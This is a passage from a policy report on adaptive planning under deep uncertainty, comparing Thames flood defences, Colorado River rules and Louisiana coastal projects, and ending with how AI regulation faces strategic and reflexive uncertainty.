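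The 2012 approval also tested the rules only lightly, because it came with no long-term source of funding. The Environment Agency's future request for billions of pounds for the barrier will be a harder test.

### A worked case on the Thames

Woodward and colleagues tried the method on a site closely resembling Thamesmead, a riverside district in southeast London. This research exercise was separate from the Thames plan's own business case. They assumed the existing defences were no longer worth the cost of repairing and compared three strategies over 100 years. Net present value is discounted benefits minus discounted costs, calculated here at Green Book discount rates and given in millions of pounds.

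| Strategy | Low emissions | Medium emissions | High emissions | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Widen the base in 2010, raise the wall in 2040 to suit the sea level | 9.4 | 14.5 | 33.5 | 19.1 |
| Widen and raise in 2010, for the medium scenario | 4.5 | 7.4 | 23.3 | 11.7 |
| Refurbish in 2010, widen and raise in 2040 to suit the sea level | 5.6 | 10.5 | 29.2 | 15.1 |

The flexible strategy, in the top row, does best in all three scenarios, so it would rank first whatever their probabilities. This is a stronger finding than the average the researchers emphasise, which depends on their assumption that the scenarios are equally likely.

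The case for the flexible strategy is weaker at a lower discount rate. At 1.4 percent, a rate based on the Stern Review of the economics of climate change, building everything in 2010 does better than the flexible strategy in the low scenario, at £25.8 million to £24.2 million. The flexible strategy still does better in the other two scenarios. Even if the medium scenario were the only alternative, the chance of the low scenario would have to be above about 75 percent to justify building everything at once.

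Two features of the exercise favour the flexible strategy. First, the researchers assume that the town's engineers will know in 2040 which scenario they are in, whereas real engineers would still be uncertain. Second, refurbishing first gives exactly the same protection as the flexible strategy, so the two differ only in cost, and refurbishing first includes the expense of repairing walls that the engineers will rebuild thirty years later. Waiting would look better on a site with sounder walls. Woodward and colleagues call their results preliminary.

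The Environment Agency's economic review of the barrier was less decisive, because four of the seven options came out nearly equal. The near-tie is a reason to wait, since choosing early would gain little and a modest change in costs could reverse the ranking. But the agency also has to count the cost of keeping land free for options it may never use.

### Why few flood schemes followed

Brisley and colleagues concluded in a March 2018 report that adaptive approaches were "not being adopted extensively" in English flood management, even though national policy favoured them. Planners still tended to prefer the precautionary approach. Much of the research was done in 2012 and 2013, so the findings mainly reflect the first years after the supplement and cannot be used to judge whether practice has improved since.

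Cost is part of the explanation. At workshops for the project, practitioners described a conflict between complex analysis and the effort they considered proportionate, which depends heavily on budgets set by government agencies. A conventional appraisal of six fixed projects needs six sets of results, while testing six sequences of decisions in six futures needs 36, each of which may require new flood modelling. The expense is trivial for a scheme the size of the Thames Barrier but may not be worthwhile for a short stretch of wall in a small town.

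Earlier research for Defra had also identified habits of mind as obstacles, including narrow definitions of the problem and aversion to uncertainty. It found few documented examples of adaptive schemes that had worked, which made it harder to argue for new ones. Many practitioners were unsure what an adaptive scheme would look like.

The Environment Agency responded by commissioning a supplementary guide built around decision trees. An analyst draws the choices available now, the choices each would leave open later, and the result of every path in each future, then compares the paths by expected value or by regret. The practitioners who tested the guide also wanted a standard set of futures, so that each team didn't have to invent its own. The guide acknowledges that this needs more research, especially on population and economic growth.

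The Treasury has since relaxed some of the rules that made flexibility hard to justify. According to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026), the February 2026 edition of the Green Book doesn't allow officials to reject a proposal just because its benefit-cost ratio is below some threshold. A proposal with a ratio below one can still be good value if it has large benefits that can't be valued in money. An agency could use this to argue for wide foundations without calculating their option value, although the Treasury also wants rigorous scrutiny of proposals with low ratios.

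The change helps practitioners who worried about the cost of the analysis less. As of June 2026, the Treasury had still not issued its promised guidance on how much detail is proportionate for schemes of different sizes.

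## Which institutional conditions let the analysis shape decisions

The same Treasury rules applied to every English flood scheme, but few followed the Thames in planning adaptively, so the rules alone cannot explain why the Thames plan went further. Pairs of similar cases that turned out differently are better evidence because they leave fewer possible explanations.

### What separated similar cases

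The appraisal rules allowed both London and small towns to plan adaptively, but only London's scheme was large enough to cover the cost of the extra modelling easily. Officials in Louisiana and on the Colorado adopted plans apparently without a comparable rule, so rules that credit flexibility seem helpful but not essential.

The Bureau of Reclamation used the same family of methods on the Colorado in 2012 and 2026, but only the second analysis was part of a binding decision. By then the old operating guidelines were about to expire, and the Interior Department could replace them without the states' agreement. The approaching expiry is the clearest difference between the two years, but by 2026 the reservoirs were also much lower and the Bureau had been exploring the methods since 2012, as Smith and colleagues describe.

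In Louisiana, CPRA used the same planning tool, under the same law, to select both dredged marshes and the Mid-Barataria diversion for the same plan. It kept building marshes but cancelled the diversion, which would have harmed a local fishery and needed political support to last through an election. Reserved money did not protect the diversion once a new governor sided with the fishermen. The state could also cite the conflicting land forecasts against its own permit, so a simulation model that all parties accept may matter most when someone wants to abandon a project.

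On the Thames, the Environment Agency has the same plan and climate projections for the barrier and the walls upstream. It can repair the barrier itself, but most of the walls have other owners, and nearly all the walls still need raising.

The speed at which conditions change also matters, because an adaptation pathway works only if its indicator gives officials more years of warning than they need to decide and build. Sea level rises by millimetres a year, which gives the Thames planners decades of warning. Lake Powell can approach a critical level after one or two dry winters. That leaves enough time to reduce releases from its dam, as the Interior Department did in 2026, but not to build a desalination plant. Even with a slow indicator, officials can have little time to decide, as may be the case for a new Thames Barrier.

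### The conditions in the three cases

| | Colorado River | Louisiana coast | Thames estuary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One body controls the asset | Dams yes, water use no | Largely, but needs federal permits | Barrier yes, most upstream walls no |
| Duty to renew the plan | None for the 2012 study; operating rules expire | Required by law | Agency updates it every ten years |
| Reserved money | None for the 2012 portfolios | Oil-spill settlement | No long-term source |
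| Appraisal rules credit flexibility | No sign of any | No sign of any | Yes, since 2009 |
| Accepted model | Largely | For the plan, not for the diversion | No major dispute so far |
| Slow indicators | No | Land loss yes, hurricanes no | Yes |
| Staff able to use the methods | Yes, at first with RAND | Yes, with RAND | Yes |
| Authority to impose losses | Over three of seven states | Weak in practice | Little tested |
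| Protection against a change of government | Weak | Programme yes, diversion no | Plan survived; main choice not yet made |
| **Analysis used** | Yes, to design options in 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| **Plan adopted** | Not in 2012; yes in 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| **Action carried out and survived** | Too early to tell | Many projects yes, diversion no | Repairs yes, barrier undecided |

On the Colorado in 2012, capable staff and a shared model were enough to get the analysis done and read. Adoption also required someone with the authority to decide. To carry out the hardest parts of these plans, officials need money, power over the people who stand to lose, and support that lasts longer than one government.

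Planning on the Colorado stalled for lack of authority to impose losses. More accurate simulations would not give the Interior Department power over the four upstream states or determine who ought to give up water.

In Louisiana, the diversion lacked protection against a change of government. The programme as a whole still passes unanimously, probably because it spreads money along the coast and most projects have few opponents. But the diversion's benefits would have taken decades to appear, while oystermen could expect losses soon after it opened.

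The Thames plan is proceeding, but it has no money set aside. The government is investing £1.4 billion in more than 600 flood projects in 2026–27, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), which republishes ministerial statements. At that rate, a £20 billion barrier would use all of the national programme's funding for about 14 years. Brisley and colleagues list the availability of funding, along with climate and population growth, as largely outside a flood manager's control. An agency in that position can decide when a barrier is needed without being able to ensure that there is money to build it.

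### The Dutch Delta Programme

The Netherlands meets more of these conditions than any of the three main cases. Its Delta Programme covers flood protection, fresh water and the adaptation of towns and land to a changing climate. A government commissioner proposes measures each year, and a national Delta Fund helps pay for them. According to the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Vaststelling van de begrotingsstaat van het Deltafonds voor het jaar 2026* (2025), the central government worked on the latest edition of the programme with provinces, municipalities and the regional water boards, and the minister sent it to parliament under article 4.10 of the Water Act.

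Officials at the Dutch Delta Programme reject detailed blueprints for the next 50 to 100 years. The programme's *Adaptive delta management* explains that the country must be able to change its measures but must also prepare early, because the Delta Works, its sea defences, took decades to complete. The current strategies are due for revision in the run-up to 2027, according to the Dutch senate's website.

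If the list is right, the Dutch should do better than the others at carrying out their plans. They appear to be good at keeping the plan up to date. But in the Delta Programme for 2025, the Delta Commissioner reported that there was not enough money for the necessary dike upgrades, mainly because more dikes needed work than previously thought. He also wanted employers and educators to train more professionals. In the Delta Programme for 2026, he wrote that it was increasingly clear what the country must do and the main question was how to organise it.

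So a legal duty and a dedicated fund don't guarantee enough money or workers. The Dutch duty does at least bring the shortfall to parliament's attention, which the Thames planners can't count on.

Monitoring also has to inform decisions. *Keeping track of adaptation in the Dutch delta* (2016), from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, called for clear arrangements for how officials would use monitoring results when deciding whether to adjust the strategy. *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) uses Dutch work to illustrate how planners can avoid arguments about acceptable risk by putting measures in order while leaving the exact thresholds vague. This makes a plan easier to agree on, but an official who would rather not pay can later deny that conditions have reached the threshold.

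### New Zealand's coastal guidance

New Zealand's national guidance puts adaptation pathways at the centre of coastal planning. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)* (Lawrence, Haasnoot and colleagues, 2019) reports that in an earlier local case, regional flood managers had asked for better tools for dealing with uncertainty. *What it took to catalyse uptake of dynamic adaptive pathways planning* (Lawrence and Haasnoot, 2016) follows the process through four phases over four years. A "knowledge broker", someone who brings research to the people who might use it, first framed the science to interest officials. The officials then played a simulation game, experimented with the method and finally adopted it. Lawrence and Haasnoot credit the broker and the game for the uptake, with help from events and from national and international reports.

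This suggests staff can learn the skills within a few years if they already want to. But this is one case, and the researchers cannot separate the game's effect from those of the broker and the events.

Carrying out the plans has been harder. *Dynamic adaptive pathways planning for adaptation* (2025), a review of ten years of practice in New Zealand, still describes concrete action ahead of climate damage as elusive. *A decade of dynamic adaptive decision making tools in Aotearoa New Zealand*, published by Resilience to Nature's Challenges, reports that participants in a symposium on the same decade found that governance and funding barriers remained. New Zealand fits the list well because it had guidance and trained people but lacked dependable money and clear authority.

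### Southern California's Metropolitan Water District

The Metropolitan Water District sells water to 26 local agencies and renews its long-term plan about every five years. It has its own simulation model and planning staff, and it paid RAND to test its 2015 plan. These conditions are favourable, and the analysis was thorough. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* describes 4,848 futures, made by combining 101 climates, four projections of population and water use, three assumptions about groundwater, two sets of rules for exporting water from northern California, and the success or failure of one large project.

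That project was the WaterFix, a new intake on the Sacramento River that would make supplies from the north more reliable. The plan counted as failing in a future if, before 2035, the region had more than a 10 percent chance of running short by over 10,000 acre-feet in a year. With the WaterFix, it failed in 565 of 2,424 futures, or 23 percent, and in 58 percent of the futures with high growth. Without the WaterFix, failures were much more common.

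RAND's researchers treated the loss of the plan's biggest project as one of the possible futures, which Louisiana's planners had not done with the Mid-Barataria diversion. It was a good choice, because California later withdrew the WaterFix permit application. A replacement proposal is still going through permitting, and its managers plan to publish a new cost estimate and schedule in the second quarter of 2027, according to the Delta Conveyance Design and Construction Authority's *Monthly Board Report* (2026).

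Yet RAND's account does not record any decision that followed from the study. The team tested only the existing plan and developed no alternative to compare it with. The study ended in early 2020 with a proposal to monitor rainfall, temperature and population so that the district would know when to adapt. It was internal and never published, so customers and critics could not ask the district what it intended to do about the results. Officials may have used the results in later plans without saying so. But favourable conditions don't ensure that a study changes anything, especially if it isn't meant to help choose between options.

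### When people had the analysis and chose against waiting

New Zealand's Hutt River fits the list less easily. The analysis showed that flood measures could be built up in stages, which is usually the appeal of an adaptation pathway. Haasnoot and colleagues report that residents instead asked for a large early step, moving people away from the river to give it more room. Money was available then and might not have been later, and residents also thought it fairer to end the uncertainty for the people affected.

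Their choice was reasonable. Putting off the larger measure is valuable only if the community can still pay for it later. When future funding is doubtful, people have good reason to take the money now, even if they end up building more than they need. A staged plan therefore needs a believable promise of money for its later stages, which the Thames plan also lacks.

In a Swedish study, the method made planners more aware of the uncertainty in long-term sea-level rise, but they used that uncertainty to justify fixed solutions instead of adaptive ones. Haasnoot and colleagues attribute this to perceived legal constraints, inexperience, and reluctance to prescribe future actions that might be hard to enforce. For example, if a municipality tells a developer today that it may order a building's removal in 2060, it has to rely on a later council to give the order.

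The law can create a similar obstacle in the United States. Haasnoot and colleagues cite research showing that American agencies are allowed to write adaptive water plans, but that courts have rejected such plans for being too vague about how the agency would meet its legal duties. The Interior Department's framework for the Colorado could face this objection because it sets wide limits and leaves the actual rules for later. Press accounts of Nevada's lawsuit do not mention the objection, so for now it is only a risk.

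### Disasters as a rival explanation

An agency's powers may explain less than they seem to, because a disaster may produce both a stronger agency and the willingness to spend. Louisiana's legislature created CPRA after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita, and London got its barrier after the flood of 1953. New York used adaptation pathways after Hurricane Sandy, when, according to Haasnoot and colleagues, residents were less willing to accept risk.

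The Colorado partly supports this view. Its reservoirs have shrunk over a quarter of a century, with no sudden disaster that might have forced the states to settle. But CPRA still wins unanimous votes two decades after Katrina. Public memory of the storms has had time to fade, so the annual plans and dedicated money probably explain some of that support by now.

### What reviews of uptake add

The most direct test of the list is Malekpour and Newig's *Putting adaptive planning into practice* (2020). They analysed 40 real applications of adaptive planning around the world, assessed how closely each followed an ideal process, and tested the apparent barriers and enablers for statistical significance. Most applications were far from the ideal. Adaptive planning required a dedicated organisation to coordinate and broker, and investment plans that looked beyond the next budget. These findings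 support two items drawn from the main cases, reserved money and a responsible body. But every case in the sample had tried adaptive planning, so the comparison cannot explain why other agencies never start.

Haasnoot and colleagues began with 1,442 papers that cite at least one of three founding works on pathways, and studied 238 in depth. Of these, 167 contained a case study, and 68 of those involved stakeholders, though their involvement doesn't mean that anyone adopted the result. The researchers conclude that few pathways have been fully implemented anywhere, for three reasons: most planning instruments are designed for a fixed plan, officials don't want to create uncertainty for developers, and developers press for quick profits while politicians face short terms of office. Although the method depends on noticing a threshold in time, only 18 papers named indicators to monitor, and only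 13 set values that would trigger action.

They also cite a survey of 13 pathways projects in Australia. Many local councils there had adopted the approach for their decisions. But uncertainty over who was responsible and what the legal and financial consequences would be was a major obstacle to acting on the results.

Most published applications provide little evidence about institutions. *Decision making under deep uncertainties* (Bonjean Stanton and Roelich, 2021) reviewed 43 documents describing 37 infrastructure cases. About 80 percent were demonstrations or research exercises rather than work done for a decision maker. The review did not check whether any of these exercises influenced a later decision, so the share with practical effects could be higher than this suggests. It also excluded work in Dutch, although the Netherlands is one of the places where planners use the methods most.

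Only about 3 percent of the documents treated policy as uncertain, so the others probably would not have allowed for a change like the one that ended the Mid-Barataria diversion. None of the cases took account of how an organisation's goals and culture limit what it can choose, so the agency concerned may have been unable to adopt some of the strategies that looked best in the simulations. Dutch practitioners Bloemen, Hammer and colleagues (2019) had also warned, in *DMDU into Practice*, that there were no general rules for organising the use of these methods in a real planning process.

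A more recent explanation is that the tools are hard to find. Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, report that practical use remains limited, partly because access to software and guidance is scattered. They surveyed the field's mailing list, which has more than 1,400 members, and received 33 entries. After adding their own and removing unsuitable ones, they catalogued 16 tools and 28 guides and other resources. A better catalogue might help a small council get started, but it would not have helped much in the three main cases, where the analysts had good software and the problems arose later. The survey also went to people already interested in these methods, so it could not show why others don't use them.

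Climate planning outside this field has similar weaknesses. *Adaptation planning in large cities is unlikely to be effective* assessed 59 large coastal cities on 53 measures of credibility and legitimacy and reached the conclusion in its title. It predicts how well plans will work from their content and the process behind them, so it doesn't show that the plans failed. Still, it suggests that deep-uncertainty methods are not the main reason plans go unfulfilled.

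### How much weight the list can bear

Nine conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 512 ways. The three main cases and the three outside ones cover at most six of those combinations, so they cannot isolate the effect of any one condition. Comparisons within a case are stronger, because the marshes and the diversion shared an agency, a law and a planning tool, but the diversion was much bigger and more expensive than most marsh projects.

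The choice of cases creates another bias, because researchers write about large, well-funded plans that reached publication, and agencies seldom publish accounts of analyses they commissioned and then dropped. The Metropolitan study is a partial exception, but it became public only because its analysts later described it.

Much of the record was written by people who did the work. David Groves helped write the Metropolitan account, a chapter on the 2012 Colorado study and reports on Louisiana's planning tool, and he worked on all three projects. Haasnoot helped develop the pathways method that she and her colleagues later reviewed, and they judged its effect on decisions mostly from their own experience and planning documents. Insiders know things that outsiders don't, and Haasnoot and colleagues openly report disappointing results, but insiders also have reason to see influence where officials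 merely listened politely. The best independent evidence comes from the Mid-Barataria diversion, because a governor, fishermen, engineers and journalists argued about it in public. Outsiders therefore examined this failure much more closely than the successes.

There is no record of what the agencies would have done without the analysis. CPRA might have dredged many of the same marshes, and the Environment Agency would surely have repaired its gates. Agencies could make the analysis's effect easier to judge by writing down which options they favour before they see the results. The Thames has the closest thing to such a record, because the Environment Agency named its preferred barrier options in 2012, before the economic review that led it to keep all of them open.

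## When the analysis justifies or postpones a choice

An agency can commission, publish and cite an analysis without letting it affect the decision. Officials may use it to lend authority to a choice they have already made, which political scientists call legitimation. They may also use it to postpone a choice, by saying that they need more study or want to keep their options open. Deep-uncertainty planning is open to both criticisms, because few outsiders can check thousands of simulations and its practitioners often recommend keeping options open.

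### Analysis as cover for a choice

The sociologist Carol Weiss described several ways in which governments use research in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979). In what she called political use, people have already taken a position because of their interests or ideology, and they use research as ammunition. In tactical use, the findings hardly matter, because an agency under pressure to act can reply that it has a study under way. Weiss considered political use legitimate as long as nobody distorted the findings and the other side had access to them too.

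Louisiana struggled to meet the second condition. One administration apparently kept FTN's lower estimates of the land the Mid-Barataria diversion would build off the formal record, and the next used them against the project. If the new chairman's account is right, withholding the estimates was the worse abuse, because opponents could not use evidence they had never seen.

Arizona's position in court is a milder example from the Colorado. In KJZZ's *Arizona joins Nevada in Colorado River lawsuit* (2026), law professor Rhett Larson explains that both states call the federal analysis fundamentally flawed. Both want the court to strike down the ten-year framework, but Nevada also wants the two-year rules struck down, while Arizona wants to keep them because they give it some predictability and include the deal it has been negotiating with Nevada and California. Arizona's reasons are sensible,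 but its view of the analysis doesn't decide its position on the two-year rules.

It is harder to spot an analysis being used to justify a choice when the list of options settles who loses before anyone runs a simulation. The Bureau of Reclamation's final environmental statement, *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), compares alternatives in its summary. Their largest yearly cuts to the Lower Basin range from 0.6 to 4.0 million acre-feet, while the yearly savings specified for the Upper Basin range from zero to 0.35 million. Ranking those alternatives could not show what would happen if the Upper Basin had to save 1 million acre-feet a year. Nevada makes a related complaint in its lawsuit, accusing the Interior Department of failing to consider a reasonable range of alternatives, according to National Law Review's *Interior’s Post-2026 Colorado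 River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge*.

The Bureau can reply that its study area starts at Lake Powell and that the department lacks the power to impose large cuts on the Upper Basin. That is a good reason not to adopt an alternative with such cuts, but a weaker reason not to simulate one, because the result would have given the seven governors a figure to bargain over.

The choice of scores can also hide losses. In Audubon's *Joint Comment Letter on the Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2026), conservation groups object to judging alternatives mainly by whether Lake Mead nears "dead pool", the level at which water can no longer flow out through the dam. Cities, power users and wildlife suffer well before the lake falls that far. The groups also object that the robustness scores give wet futures and high starting reservoirs the same weight as the dry conditions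 people now expect. An alternative can therefore earn part of its score in futures that few people still consider likely. The groups have an interest in the outcome, since one of the alternatives began as a conservation proposal. The Bureau's final summary partly addresses this objection about weighting by reporting results separately for four bands of river flow, the wettest of which is 12 to 13 million acre-feet a year.

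### How more study can prolong a dispute

Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, argued in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004) that research often fails to settle disputes over values and can prolong them. Nature is complicated enough for each side to find sound studies that suit its priorities. Different disciplines also examine different parts of a problem, and each part tends to matter more to one side than to the other. Further research gives both sides more evidence to cite. He concluded that people need to bring the conflict of values into the open and settle it politically before science can help much.

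The Colorado fits this account fairly well. In 2004 the Bureau of Reclamation began investing heavily in better predictions of the river's flow. Its staff report only limited improvement since, and the states have kept arguing about who should use less. In KANW's *Feds to impose new cuts on lower Colorado River states* (2026), the four Upper Basin governors say that the framework is not "a final solution" but lets officials manage the river while talks continue. Their states face no compulsory cuts in the meantime, so they have little reason to hurry.

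Postponing a choice can make planning harder for the people who depend on it. *Colorado River Operations After 2026*, a briefing by Racz, Herder and Buchwalter for clients of the law firm Clark Hill, concludes that the framework leaves the hardest disputes over allocation unresolved and moves critical choices into recurring cycles. Water users may not learn how much water they will get until shortly before they have to set their budgets, crop plans and building schedules. The lawyers advise clients to write the risk of shortage into long-term contracts.

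Sarewitz's argument does not cover every dispute, though. How much land a diversion would build is a factual question, and Louisiana could have narrowed the disagreement by having both groups of modellers run the same assumptions. Settling values first is also hard, and the seven states tried for years and failed. Analysts can sometimes leave the disagreement unresolved by finding an option that people with different values or forecasts all accept, such as the wide foundations in the sea-defence example.

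### When waiting is the right choice

Waiting makes sense when people are likely to learn something that would change their choice and the wait costs less than the knowledge is worth. In symbols, wait if:

q × S > D

Here q is the probability that new information will change the choice, S is the average saving when it does, and D is the net cost of delay. To get D, add the damage during the wait, rising prices, and the expense of keeping the options available, then subtract anything the delay saves, such as interest on money not yet borrowed.

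Suppose, with invented figures, that a city must choose between two sites for a flood barrier. Five years of surveys have a 20 percent chance of changing the choice, which would save £500 million, so the expected gain from the surveys is £100 million. If keeping both sites free costs £15 million a year, waiting costs £75 million, and the city should wait. Now suppose that waiting also means the barrier would open five years too late, adding £10 million a year in expected flood damage. Waiting then costs £125 million, so the city should choose now.

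The break-even value of q is D ÷ S, or 15 percent in the first case and 25 percent in the second.

The inequality also shows when Sarewitz's warning applies. If the dispute is about fairness, another study of river flow has almost no chance of changing anyone's position, so q is close to zero and even a little harm from delay is too much. A negotiation or a court ruling might change positions, but officials who delay for that reason are waiting for a political process and should say so.

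By waiting, the Environment Agency has learned that its options for the Thames are closer in value than it thought, and that a replacement barrier may cost far more than expected. Information this significant can justify years of delay, provided the existing barrier stays adequate.

After two more winters, officials on the Colorado will know how full the reservoirs are but will have learned little about the river's long-run average flow. Delay is very risky because the lakes have so little left in reserve. KANW reported in August that, without a major turnaround, Lake Powell would fall too low by spring for its turbines to run. The law professor Tom Romero, in ABC15's *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*, expects a wet winter to act as "a little bit of a release valve". That would help water users, but it could also let the states put off an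 agreement again.

The Interior Department can fairly answer that it has acted on the immediate danger, even though it has postponed the split between the two basins and the rules after 2028. Besides the cuts of 1.25 maf a year, the 2027–2028 rules require the Lower Basin states to conserve and store at least another 700,000 acre-feet, according to National Law Review. Audubon and the other conservation groups would still prefer larger planned cuts early on. They read the Bureau's modelling as showing that cuts of nearly 3 maf may be necessary if the river stays low, and that acting late makes deeper and less predictable cuts more likely.

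### How analysis can expose a bad bargain

People who object to a decision can also use the published analysis. For example, Nevada's figure for its largest possible loss closely matches the Bureau's modelling. An agency that only wanted to hide who loses would have been better off not modelling the split between states.

The Bureau of Reclamation's final statement also contains unwelcome findings. The agency's analysts warn that if the river becomes critically dry, even unprecedented cuts may not stabilise the reservoirs. They admit that the risk projections in earlier plans failed to convey the real danger and contributed to insufficient protection against the drought. This admission helps justify the Bureau's newer methods, but it also gives critics a specific past failure to hold against the agency.

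In Louisiana, FTN's lower land estimates and the doubled construction cost were good reasons to reopen the case for the diversion, and even a governor who had already made up his mind could legitimately use them. They don't show whether he then chose something better.

### Four checks

An outsider usually cannot find out what officials were thinking. Four questions about the public record can help separate use of an analysis from misuse:

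1. Did the analysis change any ranking? If officials preferred the same option before and after, the analysis may have confirmed a good choice, but it may also have been decoration.
2. Is there a trigger with a date and a responsible person? Without these, nobody can tell when "keeping options open" has turned into a refusal to decide.
3. Did anyone compute the cost of waiting? An agency that counts only the benefits of learning will nearly always find a reason to wait.
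4. Were the losers' goals among those tested? A plan can score well in every future if the harm it does is missing from the list of measures.

The table applies them to three decisions.

| Check | Colorado's two-year rules | Thames Barrier decision | Louisiana's smaller diversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A ranking changed | Not shown | Yes | Not shown |
| Trigger, date and responsible person | Yes for the reservoirs, no for the split between basins | Date yes, money no | Construction dates only |
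| Cost of waiting computed | Partly | Partly | Not shown |
| Losers' goals tested | Partly | Not shown | Not for the new losers |

The Colorado rules do best on the second check. The Interior Secretary has to issue new rules for the period after 2028, and the current rules aim to keep Lake Powell above 3,510 feet. But the Interior Department allows the Secretary to change the two-year interval, and under the ten-year framework, a forecast of Lake Powell below 3,500 feet triggers a consultation but no particular action. The Upper and Lower Basins have no deadline for agreeing on how to share the loss.

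The Bureau simulated a continuation of current operations for comparison, which gives some idea of the consequences of doing nothing new. Its five headline measures cover reservoir levels, dam releases and Lower Basin shortages, but not the harm from leaving the states' dispute open for another two years. One of the five is the average shortage for Lower Basin users, although Nevada argues that the department neglected the economic harm.

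The Thames decision clearly passes the first check, because the economic review led the Environment Agency to stop favouring two of the options. The decision is due by 2040, but the agency depends on ministers for the money, so responsibility is divided. If the barrier needs replacing by 2060, as officials think it may, the decision is due by 2030, and each year of delay after that could leave London inadequately protected for a year. Delay would then be much harder to defend, and the agency would have to publish a new date to show that it still follows its own method. It should also publish the cost of keeping riverside land free and the effect on west London of closing the barrier less often.

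Louisiana's decision to replace Mid-Barataria with the smaller Myrtle Grove project does worst, although it may turn out to be a good choice. CPRA announced it without figures comparing the two projects, but a rough comparison is possible. If Myrtle Grove opens in 2029 and builds 200 acres every year, it will have built about 4,200 acres by 2050, before any losses. The Corps expected 17,300 acres from Mid-Barataria by then. Over fifty years, Myrtle Grove would build up to 10,000 acres before losses, while FTN estimated 4,700 to 8,000 acres for Mid-Barataria after losses. Myrtle Grove would also cost about a tenth as much. Which project is better value depends heavily on which model is right, and CPRA could have tested both projects in both models.

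Replacing Mid-Barataria with Myrtle Grove spares oyster growers and shrimpers most of the harm they feared, but people on New Orleans' west bank lose the reduction in storm surge that Mid-Barataria would have given them. CPRA has set construction dates for Myrtle Grove, but it has not set a condition, such as falling short of a minimum acreage by 2040, under which it would reconsider a larger diversion.

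### When one partner does better by leaving

A plan can pass all four checks and still collapse if one party gains by abandoning it. This problem can arise among neighbouring city water utilities, which can save money by building together and coordinating their response to drought. *Power and Pathways* (Gold, Reed and colleagues, 2022) examines such plans for robustness and for cooperative stability, which means that every partner has reason to stay in the plan.

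A robust plan can still give one partner a reason to leave. In an invented example, two cities share a reservoir, and each meets its supply goal in 90 percent of futures. If City A leaves and keeps its own water, it meets its goal in 95 percent of futures, while City B does so in only 60 percent. An analyst who judges each plan by how the worse-off city does would recommend sharing, but City A would gain by leaving. To keep City A in the agreement, the partners would have to change the terms, for instance by giving it more water in droughts or paying it.

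Partners can also stay in a plan and carry it out badly. Lau, Reed and Gold model this in *Evaluating Implementation Uncertainties and Defining Safe Operating Spaces*, using the Sedento Valley, a test case with several cities. They find that the effects of departing from the agreed drought measures and construction plans depend on what came before, and that some partners are much more vulnerable than others to their neighbours' actions. This inequality can increase conflict, especially when something else, such as fast-growing demand, is already weakening a partner. The researchers also map "safe operating spaces", which show how far partners can depart from the plan before a utility starts to become less robust.

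The danger remains even with a binding contract. Gorelick, Gold and colleagues point out in *Impact of inter-utility agreements on cooperative regional water infrastructure investment* that agreements rest on projections of demand and supply, and that partners can face shortages or financial trouble when these prove wrong.

The Lower Basin deal on the Colorado has the same weakness. California would keep more water by leaving, because it would lose nothing if the same total cut were allocated by seniority. It may stay to avoid a court fight over seniority or to keep good relations with its neighbours, but the deal then depends on reasons that a reservoir model leaves out.

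The Interior Department has prepared a fallback for this, in which cuts follow seniority. The fallback protects the lakes, but it also gives California a strong bargaining position and helps explain why Arizona, which would lose the most, wants to keep the two-year rules.

The Upper Basin states have an even better fallback, since they face only voluntary water savings if the seven states never agree. Renewing the rules every two years does not by itself change that. Romero told ABC15 that the lawsuits may be a way to push those states to accept some cuts. Some experts told KJZZ that the suits could still lead to a far bigger court battle, which they call the "nuclear option". Romero doubts that any of the states wants that, because a judge would then decide for all of them.

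## Is uncertainty about AI the same kind of uncertainty?

Uncertainty about AI fits the definition of deep uncertainty as well as the Colorado's does, since forecasters disagree about how the system works, how likely different outcomes are and what is at stake. But much more of it concerns actors who may react to the plan. The Bureau of Reclamation could test every alternative against the same 400 flow sequences because no rule for Lake Powell changes how much snow falls in the Rockies. An AI regulator has no such fixed set of scenarios, because companies may respond differently to a strict rule than to a light one. Deep-uncertainty methods can handle this if analysts model the responses, but hardly anyone has collected the evidence needed to do so.

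### Three kinds of uncertainty

Exogenous uncertainty is about things that do not respond to the plan, such as rainfall. Strategic uncertainty is about what other actors will choose, given what they expect the planner to do. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022) describes one source of strategic uncertainty in AI, which is that competition may lead developers to underinvest in safety to stay ahead. How much a developer spends on safety then depends partly on what it expects its rivals to spend, and on whether it expects a regulator to make everyone spend the same.

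Uncertainty about a quantity is reflexive when the quantity changes because somebody forecasts, measures or regulates it. If a regulator demands extra safeguards for any model that scores above 80 on a test, developers have a reason to produce models that score 79. The score may therefore stop being a good guide to danger once the rule is in place.

| Kind | In water and flood planning | In AI policy |
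| --- | --- | --- |
| Exogenous | Rainfall and storm tides | Whether today's training methods will stop producing better models |
| Strategic | Whether California stays in the Lower Basin deal | Whether a rival state copies a restriction or exploits it |
| Reflexive | New houses on a floodplain because a higher wall protects it | Test scores that shift once rules depend on them |

Water planners always faced uncertainty from inside the system they were planning for, as well as from outside it. On the Colorado, the hardest thing to predict was how the seven states would behave, and neither the 2012 nor the 2026 simulations covered their negotiations.

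Much of the water planners' uncertainty was exogenous, and they could study that part separately. The danger line of 11.9 million acre-feet for Lake Powell is useful to every state, whatever it intends to do in the negotiations. AI uncertainty also has an exogenous part, but it is smaller. Regulation can't change whether today's training methods have a ceiling, for example, though it can change how soon developers reach it. A regulator can also do less with the answer than water planners can with the danger line.

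### A regulator's choice between two rules

An invented example shows what goes wrong when an analyst treats developers' reaction to a rule like rainfall. A regulator can adopt a strict rule or a light one, and developers can comply or evade it. If they comply, the strict rule prevents more harm. If they evade it, the strict rule is worse than a light rule they also evade, because the regulator loses sight of what they are doing.

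| Rule | Loss if developers comply | Loss if developers evade | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 1 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Light | 3 | 4 | 2 |

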